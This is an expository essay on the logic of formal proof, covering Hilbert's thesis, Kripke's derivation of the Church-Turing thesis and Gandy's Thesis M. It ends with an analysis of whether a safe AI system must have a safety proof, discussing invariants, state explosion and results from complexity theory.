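AI systems now do some of this work. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30,000 AI agents turned a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into 130,000 lines of Lean in a week, which is at most 260 lines per page. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), about 240 lines of detailed written mathematics became about 650 lines of Lean, a ratio of 2.7. Algebraic arguments grew by a small factor, but some others grew tenfold because they needed new supporting lemmas. These ratios count uncompressed lines, so they are not de Bruijn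 factors.

The length of a mathematical text is a poor guide to the work of formalizing it, because it doesn't show how much background the author takes for granted. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project on the theory of finite groups, one single-page section needed 5,034 lines of Lean and another needed 103,572, counting library code.

### Proof assistants that use type theory

Neither Isabelle/HOL nor Lean uses first-order logic. "HOL" stands for higher-order logic, in which quantifiers range over functions and sets as well as individuals. Lean uses a type theory, in which every object belongs to a type and a proposition is a type whose members are its proofs. Their libraries might seem to be evidence against Hilbert's thesis.

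But logicians can interpret both systems in set theory by reading each type as a set and each function as a set of ordered pairs. In Lean's case, a true proposition becomes a set with one member and a false one becomes the empty set. Under this reading, each rule of the system becomes a fact about sets that has a first-order proof. One can therefore convert a proof in Isabelle/HOL or Lean, step by step, into a first-order derivation. The derivation would be tedious to read, but that doesn't count against Hilbert's thesis.

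The axioms of ZFC are enough to interpret Isabelle/HOL's basic logic. Lean also has universes, which are types whose members are types, and interpreting them requires extra axioms for the existence of very large sets. Any one proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these axioms, all first-order. Lean can use its universes to prove that ZFC is consistent. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that ZFC alone is enough for every formal proof, but not to Barwise's version of the thesis.

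### What second-order logic adds

A more serious objection is that every first-order theory of the natural numbers has unintended models, even the theory whose axioms are all the first-order sentences true of them. We can show this by adding a new name c to that theory, with the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on forever. Any proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it would use only some of the new axioms, perhaps those up to c ≠ 1,000. But those are all true if c names 1,001, so by soundness there is no such proof. The completeness theorem then implies that the extended theory has a model, in which c is different from every natural number.

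Second-order logic can exclude c by stating induction as a single axiom about all properties. Zero is reachable from zero in finitely many steps, and if a number is reachable, so is its successor. The axiom therefore implies that every number is reachable, which rules out c because c is not. First-order induction covers only the properties that first-order formulas can express, and no first-order formula expresses being reachable from zero in finitely many steps.

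A similar problem arises for programs. Berk notes that first-order logic can't define "ancestor" using only "parent", since an ancestor can be any finite number of generations back. It also can't define "the program can reach this state" using only "this state leads to that one in a single step". Second-order logic can define both directly. First-order logic needs an additional theory of numbers or sets, and that theory will have unintended models of its own.

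A defender of Hilbert's thesis can admit all this and ask which *proofs* first-order logic cannot express. Second-order logic has no complete set of rules that a machine can check. If it had, every truth about the natural numbers would have a proof from the second-order axioms, since those axioms have essentially one model. A machine that listed all the proofs would then list every arithmetical truth, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. So any proof in second-order logic uses some incomplete set of rules. One can restate these rules as a first-order theory about two kinds of individuals, numbers and properties, with axioms that specify which properties exist, and every second-order proof then becomes a proof in that theory.

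Kreisel thought second-order logic might still bear on open questions. He argued that the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that ZFC neither proves nor refutes, has a definite truth value, and that further intuitive axioms might settle it. Kahle replies that this is about how to choose axioms, not about what counts as a proof once we have them. His reply succeeds as a defence of the thesis, but in making it he concedes that first-order axioms alone don't determine which numbers a mathematician is talking about.

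One could also try allowing infinitely long proofs. In 1930 Hilbert suggested a rule that if 0 has a property, 1 has it, and so on, then all natural numbers have it. But the rule has infinitely many premises, so nobody could finish checking them. Hilbert had earlier mocked talk of infinitely many inferences, "as if anyone had ever succeeded in carrying out an infinite number of them".

### Understanding and diagrams

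Published proofs rarely look like derivations. Berk gives the example of a proof in an algebra textbook by Mac Lane and Garrett Birkhoff, which includes the sentence "If m is non-negative, this may be proved by induction." This sentence tells readers what kind of argument is coming, but it is neither an axiom nor a consequence of the lines above it. Berk concludes that the passage is a proof but not a derivation, and that mathematicians accept it partly because it shows them how to construct a derivation.

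The philosopher Yehuda Rav thought that such a construction loses too much. In a 1999 essay, he compared it to a one-way bridge, because nobody can recover the original proof, with its meanings and connections, from the derivation. Enayat's *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026) develops Rav's point that mathematicians also read proofs for methods, concepts and links to other problems. For example, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, gives good reason to believe the theorem but little idea of why it is true. The proof relies on a computer check of so many cases that no individual could realistically read them all.

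Rav's observation is compatible with Hilbert's thesis, which requires only that a derivation exist. Derivations may also be less opaque than he feared. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson write Isabelle proofs in which they state the claim at each step before proving it, and they found that formalising the argument improved their understanding of it.

Arguments from pictures are a more direct challenge. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) claims that arguments that rely on intuition, as many in geometry do, cannot be encoded in Lean. Such arguments would refute the thesis if they were both acceptable and impossible to complete. But a mathematician asked to justify a step taken from a diagram can usually replace it with a statement and a proof, even if the proof is long. If nobody can, mathematicians have reason to doubt the step. The same paper notes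 that leaving out "obvious" steps leads to subtle mistakes that may take decades to find.

### Could anyone prove the thesis?

Hilbert's thesis connects a formal notion with an informal one, so some logicians think it can't be a theorem. Berk quotes J. Donald Monk, the author of a logic textbook, who described the belief that every mathematical proof expands into a first-order one as a conviction "not subject to a rigorous proof". Turing took a similar view in 1954 of a claim closely related to his own thesis. He wrote that its status was "something between a theorem and a definition", and that propaganda was more appropriate for it than proof.

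A claim can be proved even if it involves an informal notion. The logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out that everyone accepts a simple proof of the easier half of Church's thesis, that people can calculate every recursive function by rote, although "by rote" is informal. Kreisel's argument is another example. But Hilbert's thesis lacks a counterpart to Kreisel's second premise, which would be a condition that every acceptable mathematical argument uncontroversially meets and that guarantees a first-order version.

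It also lacks an analysis like the one Turing gave for calculation. Kahle compares the support for the two theses and finds no step-by-step account of what mathematicians do when they prove things. Different proof systems for first-order logic agree, but Kahle gives this little weight because their inventors built on one another's work, whereas the definitions of computability were largely independent.

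Even with a perfect general argument, someone would still have to judge whether each formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Some of the formal theorems in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* had valid proofs but were weaker than the intended ones. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes earlier findings that a proof can pass the checker even when its statement is unrelated to the intended theorem. The checker can't detect this because its input doesn't include the intended meaning.

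The best evidence for the thesis as a whole is the record of mathematics. A counterexample would be an argument that mathematicians accept but nobody can break down into first-order steps from stated assumptions, and Kahle knows of none in several thousand years of mathematics.

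## Does the formalisability of computation follow from Gödel's completeness theorem?

A calculation is a simple kind of mathematical argument, so if first-order logic can express every mathematical argument, it can express calculations too. The American philosopher Saul Kripke used this idea to derive the Church-Turing thesis from Gödel's completeness theorem. He presented the derivation in a 2000 lecture and a 2013 book chapter.

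Most logicians base the Church-Turing thesis on Turing's analysis of a person working by rote, and some regard that analysis as a proof. Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, found it hard to see how the analysis could meet modern standards of rigour. He offered what he called a simple theorem, which covers calculations by people and by machines. To extend it to all likely future calculations, he needed one further assumption, which he thought all contemporary logicians believed. In the 2013 chapter, this assumption is Hilbert's thesis.

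### Kripke's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A computation is a deduction. Its premises are the instructions and the input, and each step follows from them.
2. A first-order language can express the premises and the steps. This is Kripke's version of Hilbert's thesis.
3. Since the result follows from the premises, it has a formal proof from them, by the completeness theorem.
4. A Turing machine can find this proof by listing all formal proofs.

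So a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following instructions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first step with a program of two instructions. The first sets r to 2, and the second adds 3 to r. In first-order logic we can't write the second instruction as r = r + 3, because together with r = 2 this would make 2 equal to 5. We need to keep track of time. Let R(t) be the number in r after t instructions. The premises are then R(1) = 2 and R(2) = R(1) + 3, along with the two axioms for addition in Robinson arithmetic. The proof is short:

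1. R(2) = R(1) + 3. (Second instruction.)
2. R(2) = 2 + 3. (From line 1 and the first instruction.)
3. 2 + 3 = SSS(2 + 0). (From x + Sy = S(x + y), three times.)
4. 2 + 0 = 2. (From x + 0 = x.)
5. R(2) = SSS2, which is 5. (From lines 2, 3 and 4.)

A Turing machine can find the answer with the search from Turing's argument II, comparing each provable formula with "the premises imply R(2) = 0", "the premises imply R(2) = 1" and so on. The completeness theorem guarantees that the search will end, and soundness guarantees that the answer is right.

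Turing did not need the completeness theorem for his version of the argument, because he started from formal provability. Kripke starts from the informal idea that a result follows from the instructions and uses the theorem to get from there to a formal proof, which is why the weak version of Hilbert's thesis is enough for him.

### Instructions that no computer can follow

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first step doesn't identify anything special about computation. One can describe the successful execution of any instructions as a deduction, even if no computer could carry them out.

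The instruction "set r to 1 if machine number n halts, and to 0 if it doesn't" looks like a counterexample to Kripke's argument. If someone obeys it, it follows that r has the correct value, but no Turing machine can find this value for every n.

The instruction alone doesn't imply that r = 0. We also need the premise that machine n never halts. If we could add infinitely many premises, we could include a true one about whether each machine halts, and every value would then follow. But Kripke describes a computation as a deduction from a finite number of instructions, and no finite list of true axioms is enough to prove, for every machine that runs forever, that it never halts.

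The objection does show that the first step must be stated more precisely. The premises must be finite in number and, apart from the input, the same for every case, and they must imply the result as a definite numeral. Once we add these conditions, it no longer matters that the step covers more than computation, because a Turing machine can find the result of any instructions that meet them.

Kripke treated something like these conditions as part of what "computation" means. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) quotes a recorded lecture in which he says of a program whose steps don't follow from its instructions, or which first-order logic can't express, "I don't regard it as a computation at all." Excluding such programs protects the theorem, but it also makes the thesis partly true by definition.

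Some people have rejected the requirement that the instructions be the same for every case. The Hungarian logician László Kalmár counted a function as effectively calculable if one can work out each of its values in finitely many steps, even if every value takes a different method. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, argues that people can compute the "busy beaver" function. Its value for n is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can leave on an initially blank tape when it halts, and no Turing machine computes it for every n. Bringsjord assumes that if people are clever enough to find the value for n, they will eventually be clever enough to find the value for n + 1.

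Even if that is true, it doesn't affect the Church-Turing thesis, because people who need a new idea for each value are not calculating by rote. Stephen Kleene, another founder of computability theory, made a similar point in reply to Gödel's suggestion that the number of a person's states of mind might grow without limit. Kleene said that an algorithm is a procedure that one mathematician can describe completely to another before they use it. Nobody could do this in a finite interview if the procedure depended on states of mind that would develop only later.

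### Is the argument circular?

On the recording of Kripke's lecture, the computer scientist Michael Rabin objects that the argument is circular. Step 4 works because a Turing machine can check first-order proofs. But someone who doubts the Church-Turing thesis might think there is a stronger logic, whose proofs could be checked mechanically by a method no Turing machine can imitate. A calculation in that logic might have no first-order version. Rabin would be as surprised by such a calculation as by a machine more powerful than Turing's.

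The argument would be circular if the second step were that *some* formal system can express every computation, because logicians now define a formal system as one whose proofs a Turing machine can check. Like Turing, Kripke avoids the difficulty in Church's step-by-step argument by naming a particular logic, whose rules are older than Turing machines.

*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) discusses a related argument that really is circular. The Cobham-Edmonds thesis identifies the problems that people can feasibly solve with those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Adapting Kripke's argument to this thesis requires a formal theory of "feasible mathematics" to replace first-order logic. Stephen Cook designed the obvious candidate,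 PV, so that its functions are exactly those computable in polynomial time. Anyone who uses PV to support the Cobham-Edmonds thesis has therefore already assumed it. Kripke's own argument is not circular in this way, because nobody designed first-order logic to match Turing machines.

Rabin's objection is still a good reason to doubt that Kripke's argument will persuade a sceptic. A sceptic who takes seriously the possibility of mechanical reasoning beyond Turing machines has no reason to grant the argument's second step.

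### Trading one thesis for another

Ladha and colleagues accept Kripke's reasoning and state its assumptions explicitly. They divide it into three links, from computation to deduction, from deduction to first-order proof, and from first-order proof to Turing machines, and only the last is a theorem. Turing's analysis of rote calculation goes straight from computation to Turing machines, and it rests on an unprovable assumption of its own. Ladha and colleagues write that Kripke's route makes the unprovable assumption behind the Church-Turing thesis a corollary of the one behind Hilbert's thesis.

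Kripke needs only a small part of Hilbert's thesis, namely that first-order logic can express the steps of computations. The full thesis is about all of mathematics, and nobody has analysed mathematical reasoning in the way that Turing analysed calculation. The evidence for the part Kripke needs is very good, and he thought it obvious that his theorem covers every computation known so far. But this narrower assumption is also closer to the conclusion. Someone who found a way to calculate by rote what no Turing machine can calculate would probably have refuted both the assumption and the conclusion.

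Kripke's approach is more general than Turing's. Turing described one person who changes one symbol at a time, and Robin Gandy worried that this analysis didn't cover computers that do many things at once. Deduction handles such machines easily. One such machine is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all change at the same moment. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. A single first-order sentence that begins "for all x and t" can state this rule for every cell. The content of any cell after any number of steps follows from that sentence together with a finite description of the starting row and some basic facts about numbers.

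### Can anyone prove the Church-Turing thesis?

Turing probably wouldn't have accepted Kripke's derivation as a proof of the thesis. In 1936 he wrote that all arguments for it are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and so "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He included his own argument II, which inspired Kripke's, in this judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he might have considered Hilbert's thesis another claim that only intuition can justify.

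In a handwritten note, Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable". We understand both well enough in everyday life, but we can have difficulty agreeing with a greengrocer on whether tomatoes are vegetables, or with a microbiologist on whether streptococci are. To show that no systematic method solves a problem, we have to be able to decide whether any given method is systematic, and an everyday understanding of the phrase doesn't enable us to do this.

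Kleene concluded in 1952 that nobody can prove the thesis, because the notion of effective calculability is vague. Elliott Mendelson disagreed, pointing to the simple proof of the easier half of the thesis. He also denied that the formal side is any clearer than the informal one. Mathematicians accept the definition of a function as a set of ordered pairs, although the concept of a set is no clearer than that of a function.

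Mendelson's point about vague terms is sound, but a proof of the harder half of the thesis would have to show that a Turing machine can imitate every rote method. Logicians have been wrong about this kind of claim before. For some time they thought that the primitive recursive functions, which use only a restricted kind of recursion, were all the calculable ones. Then in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rote but that isn't primitive recursive.

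According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing's analysis yields only a conditional theorem, because nobody has shown with mathematical certainty that his list of the limits on a person's calculation is correct.

Friedman (2016), in *Remarks on Church's Thesis*, treats the thesis as no more than a request for a striking result, namely that some unexpectedly weak conditions, closely connected to actual computation, guarantee that a function is recursive. Logicians could then compare the proposed "proofs" and criticise their conditions. For example, Peter Smith has tried to prove the thesis with a squeezing argument, but Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar G., in *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, raise three objections and find the attempt inadequate.

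### Axioms for algorithms

*A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) derives Church's thesis from four conditions. Three come from Gurevich's earlier work on sequential algorithms, a class that excludes parallel and interactive algorithms.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is an example of a sequential algorithm. It repeatedly replaces the pair with the smaller number and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller, until the remainder is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Gurevich's conditions, as Boker and Dershowitz summarise them, are roughly as follows.

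- An algorithm has states, and each state determines the next. In Euclid's method, a state includes the current pair of numbers.
- Each state is a structure of the kind that first-order logic describes, and it makes no difference what the objects in it are. Euclid's method works in the same way on strokes as on decimal numerals.
- A finite list of expressions, fixed in advance, determines every step. For Euclid's method, the list contains the two numbers, the remainder and 0, however large the numbers are.

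Gurevich proved that any algorithm that meets these conditions is equivalent to an "abstract state machine", a program of conditional assignments such as "if b is not 0, replace a with b and b with the remainder of a divided by b".

These conditions place no limit on the basic operations. Euclid's method takes a remainder in one step, and another algorithm could decide in one step whether machine n halts. Dershowitz and Gurevich therefore add a fourth condition, that the operations available at the start correspond to recursive functions on the natural numbers. Boker and Dershowitz see some circularity in this, since the aim is to show that calculable functions are recursive.

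Their own 2005 version avoids the problem. It allows only finite data at the start, apart from a supply of objects that can each be constructed in exactly one way, as every natural number is constructed from zero by repeatedly taking successors. Boker and Dershowitz later showed that the two versions define the same notion of effective calculation, so the circularity was not essential.

Critics say that such proofs only replace the original question with the question of whether the conditions cover every effective method, which is about as hard to answer. The same objection applies to Kripke's argument, but the axioms divide the assumption into parts, so a doubter can say which part is wrong. Gödel, for instance, could have objected to the requirement that the list of expressions be fixed in advance. Gurevich believes that his conditions capture sequential algorithms, but he doesn't think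 any definition can capture algorithms in general.

### Thesis M

The Church-Turing thesis is about methods a person could follow with paper and pencil. Gandy's "Thesis M" is the different claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. The definitions of computability from the 1930s agree with each other, but this is no evidence for Thesis M, because they were all attempts to describe what people can do by rote.

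Kripke says that his theorem covers machines, but by a machine he means a program, which is an abstract object. A physical device might produce numbers that don't follow from any program. Kripke's own example is the ratio between the masses of the electron and the proton. As far as he knew, physics leaves open whether a Turing machine could compute the ratio's decimal expansion. If none could, a device that measured the ratio ever more precisely, with no limits on time or energy, would print a sequence that no Turing machine can compute.

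Gandy tried to establish Thesis M for a large class of devices, those that are deterministic and work in discrete steps. His argument has two physical assumptions, that the parts of a machine can't be arbitrarily small and that signals can't travel arbitrarily fast. *An abstract model for parallel computations* contrasts this with Turing's analysis, which relied on the limits of human memory. From the two assumptions Gandy drew four principles:

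1. A finite structure of parts, and of assemblies of parts, describes each state of the machine.
2. There is a fixed limit on how many levels of assembly a state can have.
3. A finite stock of basic parts is enough to put together every state.
4. What happens next in any region depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size.

Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything a device of this kind can, no matter how many of the device's parts work at once.

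Gandy's proof is sound, but his principles don't cover every conceivable machine. He excluded analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously. He also saw that Thesis M fails for some imaginary machines in Newtonian physics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. Quantum physics conflicts with his first and fourth principles, although Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek have since extended his proof to a quantum version of those principles. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation* (2007), deny that Gandy described every ideal physical machine.

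An accelerating Turing machine is the simplest example of a machine outside Gandy's class. It is an ordinary Turing machine except that each step takes half as long as the one before. If the first step takes one second, the machine finishes infinitely many steps within two seconds, so it can solve the halting problem. To determine whether machine n halts, it writes 0 on a chosen square and starts simulating machine n. If machine n halts, it changes the 0 to 1. After two seconds, the square contains 1 if machine n halts and 0 if it doesn't.

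The accelerating machine refutes Thesis M if "machine" includes anything we can describe, whether or not the laws of physics allow it. But it is only notional. If its squares were a centimetre wide, its head would have to move faster than light by the 36th step. It also doesn't refute the Church-Turing thesis, since nobody can calculate by rote at ever-increasing speed. Kripke's argument doesn't apply to it either. When machine n runs forever, the final 0 depends on all of the infinitely many steps, and no finite number of them implies it.

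The "relativistic" computers described by István Németi and his colleagues are harder to dismiss. These machines would use gravity's effect on time to let an observer learn the outcome of an endless computation after a finite wait. Németi and his colleagues maintain that this conflicts with no accepted scientific principle and that people might even build such a computer someday. Nobody has built one yet, and whether Thesis M holds for machines that obey the actual laws of physics is an open question.

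### Finished runs and endless ones

These possibilities matter little for verifying ordinary digital computers, which are designed to follow programs that a person could also follow. Kripke's argument extends to such programs what Turing's translation established for Turing machines. If first-order logic can express a program's instructions, whatever language they are written in, then every finished run has a formal proof that the instructions lead to its result.

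This is a proof of an output claim. Suppose we add a third instruction that sends the two-line program back to its second. The number in r is then 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on without end. We can follow the run to any particular stage and prove that the number there isn't a multiple of 3. But the claim that r is *never* a multiple of 3 is a behaviour claim. It isn't the result of any stage of the run, and Kripke's first step doesn't give us a deduction of it.

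A proof by induction works instead, as it did for the machine that writes 010101... forever. The remainder when r is divided by 3 starts at 2, and adding 3 to r doesn't change it, so it is always 2. But the program's instructions don't include the principle of induction.

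## If a system is safe, must a proof of its safety exist?

Most safety requirements concern what a system never does, and no stage of a run can prove a claim of that kind. Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless hold that a safe system must have a proof of its safety. Their argument relies on the completeness theorem and takes up only a few sentences of their paper:

1. Any statement that is true in all models has a proof. (This is the completeness theorem.)
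2. Even the largest computers have only a finite number of states.
3. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most things people can, may well find that way. If it is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.

They conclude that people need technology for which a safety proof exists.

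Some readers took this as a promise that formal methods can secure anything people want to be safe. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues for extreme scepticism that formal methods can provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Omohundro replied that critics had the implication backwards. He claims that if a system actually guarantees a safety property, then there is a formal proof that it does, not that formal methods can guarantee any property someone might want. He also claims that making the proof explicit has many benefits where it is practical.

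This is the contrapositive of step 3. If a missing proof implies a violation, then the absence of any violation implies a proof. So the clarification removes a misreading but doesn't change the inference.

The argument depends heavily on what "guarantees" means. It could mean that the property follows from an accurate description of the system. If so, the property is true in every model of the description, and the completeness theorem does yield a proof. But it could also mean only that the system never in fact violates the property. The argument then has to get from a fact about one real system to a claim about all the models of some axioms, and only step 2 could do this. Leaving step 2 out at first makes it easier to see how much the argument depends on it.

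### A search for a contradiction

Let T be a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list. ZFC is an example, if it is consistent. A simple program goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each one is a proof in T of 0 = 1, and halts if it finds one.

Suppose an engineer adds this search to the boiler program from earlier. The search runs in the background between readings, on a computer with unlimited memory, and if it halts, the program locks the relief valve shut. Since T is consistent, the search never halts, so the valve never locks.

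T can't prove that the search runs forever. T is strong enough to prove that this claim is equivalent to T's consistency, so a proof of the claim in T would give a proof in T of T's own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

T doesn't prove that the search runs forever, so by the completeness theorem, T has a model in which the search halts. In that model, some object c satisfies the formula for "the search has halted after c steps". But c can't be an ordinary number, because for each ordinary number n, T proves that the search has not halted after n steps. The proof is a transcript of those steps. So c comes after all the ordinary numbers, like the extra times at which the machine that writes 010101... was in its halting state. Adding induction ruled out those extra times, but T already includes induction and still has a model containing c.

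An attacker can't exploit c, because the program never reaches step c and the valve keeps working. The property has no proof in T, yet it can't be violated, so step 3 fails for programs with unlimited memory.

bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes another such machine, which is in effect Gödel's sentence G turned into a program. It lists the theorems of T and stops if it finds the statement that it never stops. If T's theorems are true, the machine never stops and T can't prove this, for the same reason that G is true but has no proof.

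Nobody would build a boiler controller like this, but even a contrived counterexample refutes step 3, since the violation in that step *must* exist. A fairer objection is that the engineer could easily have written the program differently. Suppose the search halts on a proof of 0 = 1 only if it has not already found a proof of 0 ≠ 1. A proof of 0 ≠ 1 is short, so the search soon finds one and can never halt after that. T can prove this, and it can also check that the search does not halt on any of the finitely many earlier strings. If T is consistent, both versions of the search run forever, but T can prove this only for the modified version.

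This effect also appears in the second incompleteness theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that one can describe a theory's axioms in an unusual way that picks out exactly the right axioms, yet lets the theory prove the consistency statement based on that description. The theorem therefore applies only when the consistency statement uses a notion of proof about which the theory can prove some basic facts.

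A small redesign can therefore sometimes make a safe system provably safe. That is a good reason to design systems with proofs in mind, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, but it doesn't mean the original system was flawed.

### Finitely many states

Step 2 assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A memory of n bits has at most 2^n configurations. If the program takes no input, each configuration determines the next, so within 2^n steps the program either halts or repeats a configuration. Once it repeats one, it goes through the same cycle forever, so if it hasn't done anything unsafe by then, it never will.

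A program that takes input can be checked in much the same way. We start a list with the initial configuration, add every configuration that one step can lead to on any permitted input, and repeat this for each new entry until there is nothing left to add. The list has at most 2^n entries. If none of them is unsafe, the list amounts to a proof that the program is safe.

Step 3 is therefore correct for a closed machine with finite memory, including one that searches for a contradiction. The search eventually runs out of memory, and a transcript of everything up to that point proves that it never locked the valve.

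The argument hardly needs the completeness theorem any more, since the list is already a proof. But restating it in terms of models shows what step 2 contributes. We can write axioms that name every configuration, state that they are all different and that there are no others, and specify which leads to which. Every model of these axioms is an exact copy of the machine, so it cannot contain a stray object like c. Anything true of the machine is therefore true in every model, and by the completeness theorem it can be proved from the axioms.

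The list of configurations is too long to be practical. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which gives 2^8192 configurations, or about 10^2466, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Each additional bit doubles the number of configurations, and engineers call this growth the state explosion problem.

If a program visits only a tiny fraction of its possible configurations, the list is much shorter. But in general, "a proof exists" means only that such a string exists mathematically, not that anyone could write it down, store it or check it.

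This also weakens step 4. If engineers look for a safety proof and don't find one, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe with a proof too long to write. In practice, they can't use the finite-state argument to tell which. Even if a violation exists, it might occur only after 10^2000 steps, which is longer than any attacker could wait. Tegmark and Omohundro write elsewhere in the paper that if no proof exists, malicious AGIs will "very likely" find the vulnerabilities. That sounds more cautious, but it still assumes that vulnerabilities exist and are within reach.

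### What makes a safety proof short

Short proofs about enormous numbers of configurations are common. Suppose a program has an 8,192-bit register that starts at 0. At every step the program adds 2, and when the register overflows, it goes back to 0. The safety requirement is that the register never holds an odd number. The register's last binary digit starts as 0, and neither adding 2 nor returning to 0 changes it. So the register never holds an odd number. This proof takes two sentences, while a list of the reachable configurations would have 2^8191 entries.

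"The final digit is 0" is an example of an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. An invariant proves safety if no unsafe configuration has it. It can also hold for many configurations that the program never reaches, provided they are all safe, and this often makes a simple description possible.

Every safe program has at least one suitable invariant, namely the property of being a configuration the program can reach. But describing this property may require listing every such configuration. A short safety proof needs an invariant with a short description and a short argument that each step preserves it.

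Tegmark and Omohundro expect well-designed programs to have proofs of safety. They write that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct, and that they divide large programs into parts they can reason about separately. Dividing a program this way makes proofs easier to find. There are about 10^60 candidates for a 200-bit proof, but if the task splits into two independent 100-bit proofs, the total falls to about 2.5 × 10^30.

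This is plausible for programs that people wrote to be understood. Omohundro also recommends avoiding designs whose safety depends on something hard to predict. If nobody knows how long a program's search for a solution will take, the designer can set a time limit and add a safe fallback. It is then easy to prove that the program stays within the limit, whatever happens in the search. But Omohundro acknowledges that people rely on properties they can't prove. Much of cryptography, for example, assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers add this assumption to their axioms, and if it is false, their security proofs may not apply to anything.

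Complexity theory gives a reason not to expect a short safety proof for every safe program. In general, determining from a program's text and memory size whether it can ever reach an unsafe configuration is a PSPACE-complete problem. Roughly, this means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with no time limit and an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

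If every safe program had a proof of moderate length in some system with an efficient proof checker, safety would belong to NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that is quick to check. Since safety is as hard as anything in PSPACE, NP and PSPACE would then be the same class. Nobody has ruled this out, but most complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be larger. If they are right, then in any such system some safe programs have no proof of moderate length.

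In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses results of this kind to argue for a trilemma, in which no verifier for very expressive systems can always be right, settle every case and run quickly. He adds that for some specifications of a fixed finite system, every method takes exponential time unless P = PSPACE, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The exponential-time claim is too strong, because P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time methods, and some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The trilemma needs only the weaker conclusion that no polynomial-time method exists. The trilemma is, as he notes, about the worst case, so many particular specifications may be easy to verify.

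### Memory that can grow

The limit of 2^n configurations applies only if n counts every bit of memory the program can use. A program that can write to a remote server, or ask a person to keep notes for it, can store far more than its own memory holds. Turing's example of a person who leaves a note at the end of each sitting also involves storing information outside the person's own memory.

A Turing machine is a small finite device attached to an unlimited storage tape. The device alone has only a few states, and we could list everything it does in response to each symbol. With the tape, though, it can carry out any computation, including the search for a contradiction. So knowing that a computer has finitely many states doesn't settle much if it can also use storage that nobody has counted.

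One response is to count the outside storage too. The total is still finite, so the argument from exhaustion still works, but the list becomes even longer and someone has to establish that there is no more storage. The alternative is to prove that the program is safe with any finite amount of storage.

This second claim may have no proof even if every particular case has one. For each number n, T can prove that a contradiction search with n bits of storage never finds a contradiction, since the proof is a transcript of the search, which ends when the storage is full. But T can't prove this for *every* n, because that would again prove its own consistency.

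Ignoring infinite models doesn't avoid the trouble, even though it seems to come from infinite numbers like c. Suppose we call a first-order sentence valid if it is true in every finite structure. No system with machine-checkable proofs can prove all and only the valid sentences. If one could, a machine could list those sentences by going through all the proofs, and the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no machine can list them.

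Trakhtenbrot's theorem follows from the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita sketches the argument, which adapts Turing's translation of machines into first-order logic. For a given machine M, a single sentence describes a table of M's run, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of tape. The sentence puts the moments in a definite order, with a first one, and requires M to be in its halting state in some row.

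If M halts, the table of its run is a finite structure that makes the sentence true. If M runs forever, no finite structure makes it true. We can number the rows of a finite table 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the last, so every row shows a real stage of M's run, and M isn't in its halting state at any of them. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts.

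Suppose a machine could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. We could then find out whether M halts by running M while watching the list, because either M would halt or the negated sentence would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

First-order logic has a complete set of rules if we allow all structures, but theories of arithmetic then have stray models in which programs halt at infinite times. Allowing only finite structures eliminates those infinite times, but then no complete set of rules exists.

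Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite hardware doesn't make its safety verifiable in general, because proving a system safe on one configuration doesn't prove it safe on all of them. He also uses Rice's theorem, which concerns algorithms that judge programs by their behaviour. He is right that no single proof system can prove every true claim of the form "this is safe at every size", but many such claims do have proofs. The argument about the register that always adds 2 doesn't use the number 8,192, so it works for registers of any size.

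### Do stronger axioms help?

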